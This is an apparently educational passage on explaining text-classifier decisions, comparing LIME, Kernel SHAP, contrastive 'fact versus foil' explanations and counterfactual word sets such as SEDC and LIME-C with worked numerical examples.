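- Missingness: an input that is missing from the document gets a weight of zero.
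- Consistency: if the classifier changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before, whatever other words are present, the word's weight does not fall.

These conditions are a good reason to use Shapley values to divide up a score. *Explaining by Removing* argues that, of the methods it compares, Shapley values give the most complete explanation, but that the best choice can depend on the use. The conditions don't settle whether "good" supports the label in "not good film". SHAP gives "good" a value of +0.15, which would mislead a writer who wanted to raise the score by deleting a word.

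In SHAP, Lundberg and Lee define the score of a partial text as the classifier's average score over all inputs that share the remaining words. The base score, with no words remaining, is therefore the average prediction over all inputs. Deleting words or replacing them with a placeholder is a convenient way to approximate these averages.

### How Kernel SHAP differs from LIME

Computing Shapley values exactly requires the score of every subset, which is impractical for a review of thirty words. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's methods, estimates them with a weighted linear regression on altered copies, much as LIME does. It has no penalty on the coefficients, and a copy that keeps k of the d words gets the sample weight

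π = (d − 1) / [ C(d, k) · k · (d − k) ]

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from d. The weight is infinite for the full text and the empty text, which forces the surrogate to match the classifier exactly on both.

The methods are easiest to compare by the total influence of all the copies with a given number of deletions. LIME draws each number of deletions equally often, so its totals are proportional to its sample weights. For a text of ten distinct words, they are:

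| Words deleted | LIME, default bandwidth | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost none | exact match required |
| 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| 9 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | exact match required |

LIME gives almost no weight to copies of the text with only one word left, while Kernel SHAP weights them as heavily as copies with one word missing. The effect of "good" on its own therefore counts as much toward its Shapley value as its effect in the complete text.

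Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's settings are chosen by rules of thumb, so its weights can violate local accuracy or consistency. For example, with enough copies of "not good film" and the default bandwidth, LIME's weights are about 0.11 for "good", −0.49 for "not" and 0.09 for "film". The surrogate predicts 0.37 for the full phrase, but the actual score is 0.2.

"Film" gets a positive weight even though it has no effect on the classifier's score. LIME removes at least one word from nearly every copy, so nearly every copy that keeps "film" is missing "not" or "good". The especially low score of "not good" therefore appears almost only in copies without "film", and the regression attributes the difference to "film". This distortion is large because the text has only three words, and it shrinks quickly in longer texts.

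### When words work together

The four scores in the example fit this formula exactly, with each word equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent:

P(positive) = 0.5 + 0.4 × good − 0.2 × not − 0.5 × good × not

The last term is an interaction, an effect that appears only when both words are present. A linear surrogate has no such term, so the −0.5 has to go into the individual words' weights. Shapley values and the equal-weight fit split it equally between the two words, which changes 0.4 to 0.15 and −0.2 to −0.45. Leave-one-out adds the full −0.5 to each word's weight, so the weights sum to −0.80 even though the phrase scores only 0.30 below the empty text.

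A linear surrogate can miss the interaction and still look accurate. The equal-weight surrogate, 0.625 + 0.15 × good − 0.45 × not, has an R² of 0.78 and is off by 0.125 on every subset. But it predicts that deleting "good" from the full phrase would lower the score, when the deletion would raise it.

Interactions are also why the restaurant-review tree could get the same weights as a classifier that adds up words. Another example is a pair of classifiers, one that returns 1 for a review that contains "superb" or "wonderful", and one that returns 1 only if the review contains both. For a long review and a large bandwidth, "superb" and "wonderful" each get a weight of about 0.5 in both cases. The two surrogates differ in their intercepts, but LIME's list of word weights doesn't include the intercept.

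One remedy is to add a feature for each pair of words. This would make the surrogate for "not good film" exact, but a review with thirty distinct words has 435 pairs, too many for a person to read. Another remedy is to treat "not good" as a single unit, although someone has to decide in advance which words belong together. Removing this unit raises the score from 0.2 to 0.5, so its leave-one-out weight is −0.30.

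In *Anchors*, Ribeiro and colleagues replace the weights with a rule. For "This movie is not bad", the rule is that a sentence with both "not" and "bad" is positive. To test the rule, they make altered copies of the sentence that keep "not" and "bad" but may replace the other words with similar ones of the same part of speech. They accept the rule if the prediction stays the same in at least 95 percent of these copies. The rule shows that the two words matter in combination, but not how much each one contributes.

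### Repeated and absent words

By default, LIME gives each distinct word one weight, which can hide differences between the word's occurrences. In "Good cast, good music, not a good film", the first two occurrences of "good" may raise the score while the third lowers it. The single weight combines these effects, so a positive weight doesn't mean that every "good" raises the score.

Giving each position its own weight distinguishes the occurrences of a repeated word but can make the word look less important. If a classifier returns 1 whenever a long review contains "good", LIME with a large bandwidth gives the word a weight of 1. If "good" occurs three times and each position has its own weight, each gets only about 0.3. Leave-one-out gives each position a weight of zero, because removing one "good" leaves the other two.

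LIME gives no weight to words that don't occur in the document because, as Mardaoui and Garreau note, its altered copies contain only words from the original. A classifier may give a customer's complaint a low urgency score partly because the complaint lacks the word "urgent", but LIME's explanation can't include that word.

SHAP can include absent words if its inputs are the whole vocabulary instead of the words in the document. For a linear model with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee give the Shapley value of an input as

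φⱼ = wⱼ (xⱼ − average of xⱼ)

where wⱼ is the model's coefficient and xⱼ is the input's value. If "superb" has a coefficient of 2.0 and an average value of 0.05 across the collection, a review without it gets 2.0 × (0 − 0.05) = −0.10 for "superb". The absence of praise then counts against "positive". Two SHAP explanations of the same review can therefore list different words, depending on what the user chose as inputs.

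### Why a weight is not a drop in probability

Tutorials often tell readers to subtract a word's weight from the label's probability. In *A Survey of Explainable AI and Proposal for a Discipline of Explanation Engineering*, Gomes, Liu and colleagues (2023) discuss a newsgroup message that a classifier labels "atheism" with probability 0.58. They take a weight of 0.15 for "Posting" to mean that removing the word would reduce the probability to 0.43. They also describe LIME as removing and restoring words one by one, which is leave-one-out deletion. The LIME software's introductory page similarly subtracts 0.14 for "Host" and 0.12 for "NNTP" from another message's probability of 0.57 to get an expected probability of 0.31.

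These subtractions are predictions from the surrogate and are sometimes accurate. In one run on another newsgroup message, "Posting" and "Host" had weights totaling −0.29 for the label "Christian". Removing both words raised that label's probability from 0.41 to 0.68, an increase of 0.27. The subtraction tends to be accurate when a word has about the same effect whatever other words are present.

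Subtracting a word's coefficient from the score fails to predict the score without that word when the word's effect depends on the other words. In "not good film", subtracting the equal-weight coefficient of "good" gives 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05, but the actual score without "good" is 0.3. Similarly, "superb" and "wonderful" each have a weight of 0.5 whether the classifier needs either word or both, but deleting one of them changes nothing in the first case and lowers the score by 1 in the second.

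A weaker version of the same reading can also be wrong. In this version, which *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* gives, the largest weights belong to the words whose removal changes the prediction most. Suppose a classifier adds 0.8 to the score if "superb" or "wonderful" is present, and 0.2 if "moving" is present. In a long review with all three words and a large bandwidth, the weights are about 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. "Moving" has the smallest weight, yet it is the only one of the three whose deletion on its own changes the score.

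Deletion effects and Shapley values can also differ when a prediction is confident, even if each word adds a fixed amount to the logit. Suppose a text has ten words that each add 1 to the logit, starting from −5 for an empty text. The full text has a logit of 5 and a probability of 0.993. Deleting one word lowers the probability to 0.982, a drop of 0.011. The ten words are interchangeable, so their Shapley values are equal and must sum to the full rise in probability from 0.007 to 0.993. Each value is therefore 0.099, almost nine times the drop from deleting one word.

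Some weights, such as eli5's, aren't on the probability scale. The user can find out what deleting a word would do by deleting it and running the classifier again.

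## Why this label rather than that one

Suppose a classifier sorts short biographies by profession and labels one of them "dentist". The word "patients" helps explain why it didn't choose "accountant", but not why it didn't choose "surgeon", because surgeons have patients too.

### Facts and foils

Philosophers and psychologists studied why people ask for one outcome to be explained against another before anyone applied the idea to classifiers. According to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, the philosopher Peter Lipton called the event that needs explaining the "fact" and the alternative that didn't happen the "foil". The psychologist Denis Hilton held that people who ask "why P?" usually mean "why P rather than Q?" Tim Miller's 2019 survey of social-science research found that human explanations typically take this form.

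A good answer cites causes that separate the fact (what happened) from the foil (the alternative) and leaves out causes they share. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) uses a hiring decision as an example. The company hired a candidate partly because she applied, but this doesn't explain why it hired her rather than rejecting her, since she would have had to apply in either case. Her degree might explain that, but it wouldn't explain why the company hired her rather than someone else with the same degree.

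People often don't state the foil. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" is a good explanation if the alternative was drinking nothing. If the alternative was tea, that explanation fails, and "because he hates tea" would be better.

For a text classifier, the fact is the label it chose and the possible foils are its other labels. This is simpler than in everyday life, where there is no fixed list of alternatives.

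Contrastive explanations are closely related to counterfactual explanations, which look for a change to the text that would make the classifier return the foil. Some methods use the word "contrast" for a comparison between texts. *Contrast-CAT* (Han, Lee and Lee, 2025) explains a transformer's label by comparing its activations on a text with its activations on reference texts that score below 0.001 for that label, to filter out activity unrelated to the label. It explains one label, with no foil.

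### Subtracting one label's weights from another's

The contrastive weight of a word is its effect on the fact's score minus its effect on the foil's score:

contrastive weight of word j = weight of j for the fact − weight of j for the foil

A positive contrastive weight means that the word supports the fact over the foil, even if it doesn't raise the fact's score. For example, a word with a weight of −0.05 for the fact and −0.20 for the foil has a contrastive weight of +0.15 because it lowers the foil's score more.

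With LIME, users can get these weights by fitting a surrogate to each label's scores and subtracting, or by fitting one surrogate to the differences between the scores. The two routes give identical weights if they use the same altered copies and the same words. To see why, write the solution of the ridge regression as

β = (ZᵀΠZ + λD)⁻¹ ZᵀΠy = Hy

Z has a row of zeros and ones for each copy, plus a column of ones for the intercept. Π holds the sample weights, y holds the classifier's scores, and D applies the penalty to every coefficient except the intercept. The matrix H depends on the copies, the words and the settings, but not on the scores. Therefore

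H(y_fact − y_foil) = Hy_fact − Hy_foil

The linearity that Mardaoui and Garreau proved for LIME's limiting weights thus also holds exactly within a single run. In each call, lime makes one set of copies of the text and fits a separate linear model for each label the user requests. Requesting both labels in one call therefore meets the condition that both explanations use the same copies.

The same formula shows that each word's weights sum to zero across all the labels if the probabilities sum to 1. The labels' scores for any copy then add up to 1, and the best surrogate for a constant score of 1 has an intercept of 1 and word weights of zero. This doesn't hold if each label has its own sigmoid.

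Take the invented biography "She offers oral surgery to patients in Leeds" and a classifier with three labels. Suppose LIME gives these weights:

| Word | Dentist | Surgeon | Accountant | Dentist rather than surgeon | Dentist rather than accountant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oral | +0.30 | −0.25 | −0.05 | +0.55 | +0.35 |
| surgery | +0.05 | +0.15 | −0.20 | −0.10 | +0.25 |
| patients | +0.10 | +0.12 | −0.22 | −0.02 | +0.32 |

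The word "surgery" counts towards "dentist" when the alternative is "accountant", but against it when the alternative is "surgeon". Its ordinary weight for "dentist" is only +0.05, which would suggest that it hardly matters. "Patients" strongly separates the two medical professions from accountancy but barely separates them from each other. Only "oral" favours "dentist" in both comparisons.

The foil could also be every other label at once. For "surgery", subtracting the weights for both alternatives from the weight for "dentist" gives 0.05 − (0.15 − 0.20) = 0.10, twice its ordinary weight. The weight doubles for every word because each word's weights sum to zero across the labels. An ordinary LIME explanation therefore already shows why "dentist" rather than any other label, apart from a factor of two. For the same reason, a contrast adds no information when the classifier has only two labels.

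### When the labels keep different words

LIME usually shows only a few words, and it selects them separately for each label. If it keeps the two largest weights per label in the biography example, the list for "dentist" has "oral" (+0.30) and "patients" (+0.10), and the list for "surgeon" has "oral" (−0.25) and "surgery" (+0.15).

A user who treats missing words as zeros would give "patients" a contrastive weight of +0.10 instead of the correct −0.02, getting the sign wrong, and "surgery" a weight of −0.15 instead of −0.10. In practice the errors can be larger, because dropping words also changes the weights of the words that remain.

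Word lists for different labels can have little in common. In one run on a newsgroup message, LIME returned six words for the label "atheism" and six for "mideast", and only "Caused" and "Genocide" were in both lists. "Rice" had a weight of 0.14 for "atheism" but wasn't listed for "mideast", so the lists alone don't give its contrastive weight.

One solution is to turn feature selection off, which the package allows, then subtract the full sets of weights and show the words with the largest differences. Another is to give LIME a function that returns the fact's probability minus the foil's, so that it selects words for their effect on that difference. "Surgery" would have a better chance of appearing in this list than in the list for "dentist", where its weight is the smallest of the three.

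### Which score to contrast

So far the contrast has been a difference between two probabilities. Let p be the probability of the fact and q the probability of the foil. There are at least three ways to compare them:

| Contrast score | Range | Can a third label change it while p/q stays fixed? | Can users get its LIME weights by subtraction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference, p − q | −1 to 1 | yes | yes |
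| Log-odds, log(p/q) | unlimited | no | yes, from weights for logits or log-probabilities |
| Two-label share, p/(p + q) | 0 to 1 | no | no, it needs its own fit |

The log-odds equal the fact's logit minus the foil's logit, because the softmax denominator cancels. The two-label share is the sigmoid of that difference. It is the probability the classifier would give the fact if the fact and the foil were the only labels.

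The difference in probability can make a word seem to separate two labels when the word actually affects a third. Suppose the scores for dentist, surgeon and accountant are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and deleting "patients" changes them to 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40. "Dentist" is twice as likely as "surgeon" both before and after the deletion, so the log-odds and the share p/(p + q) don't change. But the difference p − q falls from 0.30 to 0.20, which gives "patients" a weight of +0.10 for "dentist" against "surgeon".

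The problem is worse when the classifier is confident. If p is 0.95 and q is 0.001, almost any change in p − q is a change in p. Compare two deletions:

| Deleted word | New p | New q | Drop in p − q | Drop in log(p/q) | Drop in p/(p + q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.0100 | 0.059 | 2.36 | 0.010 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.0009 | 0.100 | 0.01 | less than 0.001 |

Deleting word A makes the foil ten times as likely, while deleting word B barely changes the ratio of the two labels' probabilities. Ranking words by the difference between those probabilities still puts B above A.

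*The Unheard Alternative* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) shows that subtracting the foil's probability can leave an explanation nearly unchanged in speech translation. An English speaker's "I am curious" becomes "curioso" or "curiosa" in Italian, depending on the speaker's gender. To find which parts of the recording decided the ending, the researchers masked random parts of the sound and scored each part by its effect on p − q or on p/(p + q), where p is the probability of the ending the model chose and q is the probability of the foil, the other ending. For English to French, the maps based on p − q had a correlation of 0.93 with ordinary maps that used no foil, compared with 0.33 for the maps based on p/(p + q).

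To test which method's map was better, Conti and colleagues also deleted the parts of the input that each method ranked highest. When they removed 2 percent of the input according to p − q, the model produced one of the two competing words in fewer than 20 percent of cases, because the deleted sound had been important for the whole word, not just its gender. When they removed 20 percent according to the two-label share, the model still produced one of the two words in more than 30 percent of cases.

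When one of the two words remained, removing the top 5 percent ranked by the share changed more than 70 percent of feminine forms to masculine. Only about 30 percent of masculine forms ever changed to feminine. Conti and colleagues suggest that the model may use the masculine as a default, in which case there is no particular sound to delete.

These results are for speech, but the arithmetic is the same for a text classifier with a dominant label. The criticism applies to differences in probability, not differences in logits, which depend only on the ratio p/q. But because LIME minimises squared errors, using logits can give a few copies with tiny probabilities a large influence on the fit. If the foil's probability falls from 0.0001 to 0.000001 while p stays the same, the log-odds change as much as if they had gone from ten to one against the fact to ten to one in its favour. The two-label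 share avoids this because it stays between 0 and 1.

### The foil inside a single probability

An explanation of one label's probability already includes a comparison with the other labels. This follows from the derivative of softmax. Raising the logit of label t by a small amount raises its probability at the rate pₜ(1 − pₜ), and raising the logit of another label s lowers it at the rate pₜpₛ. For small changes in all the logits, the total is

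change in pₜ ≈ pₜ(1 − pₜ) × [change in zₜ − Σₛ≠ₜ αₛ × (change in zₛ)]

where αₛ = pₛ / (1 − pₜ). The α values sum to 1, so the bracket compares the label's own logit with a weighted average of the others. More probable alternatives get more weight.

If the biography's scores are 0.60 for "dentist", 0.35 for "surgeon" and 0.05 for "accountant", then "surgeon" has a weight of 0.875 in this average and "accountant" has 0.125. Suppose a word raises the logit of "dentist" by 0.05 and that of "surgeon" by 0.06, and lowers that of "accountant" by 0.10. The weighted average of the other labels rises by 0.04, so the bracket is 0.05 − 0.04 = +0.01. The word slightly supports "dentist" overall, even though it lowers "dentist" relative to "surgeon", the next most likely label. If "surgeon" had a score of 0.39 and "accountant" 0.01, with "dentist" still at 0.60, the same logit changes would lower the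 probability of "dentist".

Wang and Wang proposed this weighted contrast for image classifiers in 2022. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated their experiments. In one test, they took bird photographs for which the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1, kept only the regions that an explanation marked as evidence for that species, and blurred the rest.

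The second species' average two-label share against the top species was 0.29 on the original images. It rose to 0.46 when the explanation came from the logit and to 0.76 when it came from the probability. The regions chosen by their effect on the probability therefore separated the two species much better. Eriksson and colleagues could not reproduce the look of the original heatmaps, but their numerical results followed the same pattern.

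For text, LIME's usual explanation of a label's probability therefore means something different from an explanation of its logit. The logit explanation includes words that raise every label's logit equally, although they have no effect on the probabilities. The probability explanation has an unnamed foil, which is mostly the runner-up if one alternative dominates. However, the formula describes small changes around one text, while LIME deletes large parts of it. A copy of the biography without "oral", "surgery" and "patients" may have "accountant" as the main rival, so the unnamed foil can change from copy to copy.

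### Contrasting words in a language model

Leaving the foil unnamed is a bigger problem for language models, which choose the next word from tens of thousands of candidates. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) asked why GPT-2 continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary explanations tended to highlight "from", which helps to rule out verbs that don't end in "-ing". The contrastive explanation highlighted "dog" when they asked why the model chose "barking" rather than "crying", and "stop" when the foil was "walking".

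They adapted three ways of scoring input words. Erasure blanks out one word at a time and compares the model's outputs. If q(t) is the output for the word the model chose and q(f) is the output for the foil, the contrastive score of input word i is

[q(t | full text) − q(t | text without i)] − [q(f | full text) − q(f | text without i)]

This is leave-one-out deletion with the foil's effect subtracted, so it also works for text classifier labels. It needs one model run per erased word and only black-box access.

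The other two methods use gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes as each number in a word's embedding changes. They are usually cheaper, but they require access to the model's inner workings. Yin and Neubig first compute the gradient of the difference between the outputs:

g*(i) = gradient of [q(t) − q(f)] with respect to the embedding of word i

"Gradient × input" multiplies this gradient by the word's embedding, number by number, and adds up the products. The result can be positive or negative. "Gradient norm" adds up the absolute values of the gradient, so it shows how much a word matters but not which label it supports.

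The gradient norm method has to subtract the gradients before taking the norm. Suppose an input word's gradient is (1, 0) for the chosen word and (−1, 0) for the foil. The difference is (2, 0), which has a norm of 2. Taking the norms first and then subtracting would give 1 − 1 = 0, and the input word would appear irrelevant to a choice it strongly affects.

Yin and Neubig tested these methods on pairs of sentences in which grammar determines the right word. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, the plural "teenagers" rules out "herself". They checked how highly each explanation ranked the word that settles the grammar. The score is the average of 1/rank, so it is 1 if that word always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Some of their results for GPT-2 were:

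| Choice | Random ranking | Erasure | Contrastive erasure | Gradient × input | Contrastive gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "herself" or "himself" | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| "themselves" or "herself" | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| "that grocery store" or "stores" | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| "those lucky guys" or "guy" | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

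Adding a foil improved the scores in most of the tests. The gain tended to be larger when the decisive word was further from the word the model had to predict. A random ranking scores high on the pronoun tests because those sentences are short, so the decisive word often lands near the top by chance.

The third row is an exception. In these sentences the determiner usually comes directly before the word to predict, and ordinary gradient × input tends to rank the last word highest anyway. Its score of 0.98 may therefore reflect position more than grammar. Contrastive erasure did worse than a random ranking here, but on GPT-Neo, another language model, making erasure contrastive raised its score on the same test from 0.54 to 0.81.

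The tests also assume that the model relies on the word that determines the answer under the rules of grammar. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) left out two of the sets for this reason in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*. In a sentence that begins "Many people", the model could use either word to predict a plural verb, so an explanation that ranks "many" first might be correct and still score lower.

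Ferrando and colleagues instead traced how much each input word adds to the logits in each layer, and subtracted its contribution to the foil's logit from its contribution to the chosen word's. Their rankings matched the grammatical evidence better than those from the erasure and gradient methods. In one sentence where the model had to choose between "has" and "have", their method identified the subject, "report". The contrastive erasure and gradient methods missed it and disagreed with one another. Naming the foil makes the question more precise, but the explanation still depends on how the method measures a word's effect.

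### Removing what two labels share

Jacovi and colleagues built their contrast into the last step of a neural text classifier. By that point, the network has turned the document into a list of numbers, h. For each label it multiplies h by a list of weights and adds up the products to get the logit. If w_fact and w_foil are the two labels' weights, the direction that separates them is

u = w_fact − w_foil

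The classifier prefers the fact to the foil exactly when u · h is positive. Projecting h onto u keeps only the part of the document's representation that matters for this choice:

projected h = u (u · h) / (u · u)

For example, let h be (1.5, 4), with weights (2, 1) for the fact and (0, 1) for the foil. The logits are 7 and 4. The second number in h adds 4 to both, so it doesn't affect the gap between them. Projecting h onto the direction u, which is (2, 0), gives (1.5, 0). The new logits are 3 and 0, so the gap is still 3.

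Jacovi and colleagues score a word by replacing it with a mask token, applying the projection, and measuring how far the two-label share p/(p + q) falls. The projection preserves the gap between the two labels' logits, and therefore their share. Anyone who can mask a word and read the two probabilities from a black-box classifier can thus compute the same scores without the projection.

They checked their method by planting a cue in a natural language inference task, in which a classifier decides whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. In one version, they put "Indeed," before the second sentence in every entailment example and "Though," in all the others. The cue separates entailment from the other two labels but can't separate contradiction from neutral. A good contrastive method should therefore rank it first when comparing entailment with either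 of the other labels, but not when comparing contradiction with neutral. The method passed this test in 98 percent of 1,000 examples, and in 97 percent when the cue marked contradiction instead and 96 percent when it marked neutral. This is stronger evidence than the grammatical tests, because the classifiers' accuracy of over 97 percent indicates that they used the cue.

Jacovi and colleagues then studied a classifier trained without planted cues. Earlier research had found that such classifiers tend to predict entailment when all the main words of the second sentence also appear in the first. To measure the effect of this overlap, they removed information about it from the classifier's internal representation. The effect on the share was 0.433 when the foil was neutral and only 0.006 when the foil was contradiction. Overlap therefore helped the classifier choose entailment over neutral,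 but hardly helped it choose entailment over contradiction.

Two of the researchers rewrote 180 sentences to include a negation without changing the meaning, for example changing "The street is crowded" to "The street is not empty". The negation mainly favored contradiction over entailment, with an effect of 0.195, compared with 0.051 for contradiction over neutral. An ordinary explanation for contradiction could show that "not" mattered, but not which alternative it helped rule out.

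The method can also rank the foils for a fixed set of words. Jacovi and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies from 27 professions and masked all names and pronouns. When the prediction was "paralegal", the masking lowered its share against "attorney" by 10.5 percentage points on average, against "accountant" by 1.2 points and against "composer" by 0.02 points. In these data, 9 percent of paralegals and 62 percent of attorneys are men. The classifier evidently used signs of gender to distinguish two professions whose biographies are otherwise similar.

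### Who chooses the foil

A program can use the runner-up label as the foil, which has the largest influence on an ordinary probability explanation. For debugging, the correct label is often more useful. Jacovi and colleagues used it to find out why a classifier chose the wrong label. In most of the errors they present, the ordinary explanation highlighted the same words as one of the contrastive explanations, usually the one with the correct label as the foil. They suggest that an ordinary explanation may be a contrastive one with an implicit foil.

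Neither choice of foil is certain to match the reader's question. Jacovi and Goldberg note that choosing a foil is difficult even in the philosophical literature, but that a classifier's fixed list of labels makes it easier. The program can ask the user for a foil or give a separate explanation for each possible foil.

In one procedure, the user picks an alternative label (the foil) and highlights the words that seem to support it. The program runs the classifier on those words alone. If the classifier returns the foil, the program searches for the smallest set of extra words that brings back the original label. If not, the user learns that the classifier relies on different evidence for the foil than they expected. Because the explanation depends partly on the user's expectations, two users who pick the same foil can get different answers.

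Readers who assume the wrong foil can draw the wrong conclusion from correct weights. Suppose someone wants to know why the classifier chose "dentist" rather than "surgeon" for the Leeds biography. In that comparison, "surgery" counted against "dentist", with a weight of −0.10. A reader who sees only the word's weight of +0.05 for "dentist" could easily conclude that it counted toward "dentist" over "surgeon". A list made with "accountant" as the foil would be even more misleading, since it gives "surgery" a weight of +0.25.

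SHAP has a different kind of implicit foil, an average document. Its base score is the average prediction, so its weights explain why this document scores higher or lower than average. Jacovi and colleagues cite earlier criticism that people may find the implicit foil of such methods unintuitive. A user can subtract one label's SHAP values from another's, but the differences explain why the gap between the two labels is larger or smaller than average, not why the first label scored higher. If "dentist" leads "surgeon" by 0.10 on this biography but by 0.30 on average, the differences sum to −0.20, even though the classifier chose "dentist".

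The choice of foil can also hide a fault. An auditor who asked only why the classifier chose "paralegal" rather than "composer" would find that names and pronouns had almost no effect. Comparing "paralegal" with "attorney" reveals their effect, but a program that always used the runner-up as the foil would make that comparison only on biographies where "attorney" came second.

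## The smallest set of words that changes the decision

In the Leeds biography, "oral" had a contrastive weight of +0.55 for "dentist" rather than "surgeon". This weight doesn't show whether the classifier would still return "dentist" without the word. Finding out requires deleting "oral" and running the classifier again. If the label is still "dentist", other words can be deleted too until it changes. A counterfactual word set is a set of words whose removal changes the predicted label.

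### Word sets and word weights

Martens and Provost introduced this kind of explanation in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*. They studied a classifier that flags web pages with adult content so that advertisers can avoid them. The explanation for one page was that removing the words "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult" would change its label to non-adult. "Welcome" and "enter" make sense in this list because many adult sites have an entrance page that greets visitors and asks them to confirm their age.

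A weighted list divides the credit for a score among a document's words, including words that count against the label. A counterfactual word set is unweighted and contains only the words needed to change the label, even if other words strongly affect the score.

*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) gives two reasons why weights are a poor substitute for such sets. Suppose a lender's system refuses a loan, and the largest weights belong to the applicant's income and the size of the loan. The applicant still can't tell whether changing one of them would reverse the refusal, whether both would have to change, or whether even that would fail. A feature can also have a large weight and no effect on the decision, because the decision depends only on whether the score passes a threshold.

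Both problems appear in a small example. Take the classifier that adds 0.8 to a review's score if "superb" or "wonderful" is present, and 0.2 if "moving" is present. Suppose a website labels a review "rave" if its score is at least 0.9, and "other" if not. For a long review that contains all three words, deletion gives these results:

| Deleted words | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0 | rave |
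| "superb" | 1.0 | rave |
| "wonderful" | 1.0 | rave |
| "moving" | 0.8 | other |
| "superb" and "wonderful" | 0.2 | other |

LIME gives "moving" the smallest weight of the three, yet it is the only word whose removal changes the label by itself.

With three or more labels, a change to any other label counts as a changed decision. To explain why the classifier labelled a biography "dentist" rather than "accountant", the search must continue until the classifier returns "accountant", the foil. Deleting words may never produce that label, because the biography may contain nothing that suggests accountancy.

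Martens and Provost discuss a related difficulty with default labels. Their classifier returns "non-adult" when it finds no evidence either way, so deleting words from a harmless page may never change its label to "adult". For all 46 adult pages that the classifier had missed, they did find a set of words whose deletion corrected the label. One of these pages would have been labeled correctly without the words "watch" and "bikini", which the classifier had treated as signs of harmless content.

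### Irreducible and minimum-sized sets

Martens and Provost also require that no smaller part of the set is enough. If C(D) is the classifier's label for document D, a set E of words from D must meet two conditions:

- C(D without E) ≠ C(D)
- C(D without E′) = C(D) for every smaller set E′ contained in E

A set that meets both conditions is irreducible. In the "rave" review, the pair "superb" and "wonderful" is irreducible because deleting only one of them does not change the decision. The pair "moving" and "superb" is reducible because deleting "moving" alone changes it.

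A counterfactual word set is minimum-sized if no other is shorter. Here, the minimum-sized set is "moving" alone. The pair "superb" and "wonderful" is irreducible but not minimum-sized, and both sets correctly explain the same decision. Real documents can have many such sets. With a linear classifier, Martens and Provost found an average of 25 per web page, although their program stopped expanding its search once it had ten.

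The obvious way to find the smallest set is to delete each word in turn, then every pair, then every group of three, until the label changes. A document with m distinct words has m! / (k!(m − k)!) groups of k words, which soon becomes too many to test. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, tried this search on a classifier that predicts people's gender from the films they have watched. For one person who had watched 34 films, six had to be removed before the label "male" changed, and the search took about 117 minutes. A list of 34 films has nearly 1.7 million groups of up to six, as does a document with 34 distinct words. For a person with 151 films, the program ran out of memory after the groups of four, of which there are more than 20 million.

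### Best-first search

Martens and Provost's algorithm, SEDC (Search for Explanations for Document Classification), tests far fewer groups:

1. Delete each word on its own. Any word whose deletion changes the label is an explanation.
2. Of the groups tested so far that left the label unchanged, take the one whose deletion moved the score furthest towards a change.
3. Add each of the document's other words to this group in turn, and test the enlarged groups.
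4. Return to step 2, skipping any group that contains an explanation already found.

If every choice in step 2 is good, finding a set of six words in a 34-word document takes 34 + 33 + 32 + 31 + 30 + 29 = 189 queries.

For a linear classifier with two labels, SEDC always finds a smallest set. The score is a sum of contributions, so deleting a word subtracts its contribution, as long as the other words' values stay the same. No other k deletions lower the score more than deleting the k words with the largest contributions, so if deleting those words doesn't change the label, deleting any other k words won't either.

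This argument fails for nonlinear classifiers, where a word's effect depends on which others are present. Martens and Provost tried to shorten their sets by swapping several words for fewer. The sets became one word shorter in less than 1 percent of cases, and the search took up to two hours per explanation. It covered only some of the possible swaps, so shorter sets may still have existed.

Their main test used 25,706 web pages with a vocabulary of 73,730 words, and two support vector machine classifiers, one linear and one nonlinear. With at most 30 deletions, SEDC explained 84 percent of the linear classifier's decisions and 82 percent of the nonlinear one's. The smallest sets averaged 15 words for the linear classifier and 11 for the nonlinear one. Finding the first set took about 3 seconds for the linear classifier and nearly 3 minutes for the nonlinear one, mostly because the nonlinear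 classifier itself was slow.

SEDC often fails on pages with the most evidence for the label. If a page is full of adult vocabulary, 30 deletions may not bring the score below the threshold. Wrongly flagged pages were easier to explain. For the linear classifier, SEDC found sets for 90 percent of them, averaging 9 words, compared with 76 percent and 15 words for correctly flagged pages. Some of the supposed mistakes were errors by the people who had labelled the pages. One page labelled "non-adult" had an explanation that included "porn", "hardcore", "nudity" and "explicit".

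### Deleting words in order of weight

Ramon and colleagues proposed a shortcut called LIME-C, which uses LIME to weight every word in the document. It deletes the word with the highest weight, then the top two, then the top three, and so on until the label changes. SHAP-C does the same with SHAP weights. The switching point is the number of words deleted when the label changes. A low switching point indicates that the decisive words are near the top of the weighted list.

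LIME-C can miss the smallest set. In the "rave" review, it deletes "superb" and "wonderful" and returns that pair without testing "moving" on its own. SEDC finds in its first round that deleting "moving" alone changes the decision.

LIME-C can also do better than SEDC. Suppose a classifier returns 1 if a review contains "superb" or "wonderful" and 0 otherwise, and a long review contains both. Deleting any single word leaves the score at 1, so SEDC has no basis for choosing which word to expand on and may spend many rounds on irrelevant words. LIME's copies of the review often lack both words, so LIME ranks the two words at the top and LIME-C finds the pair at once.

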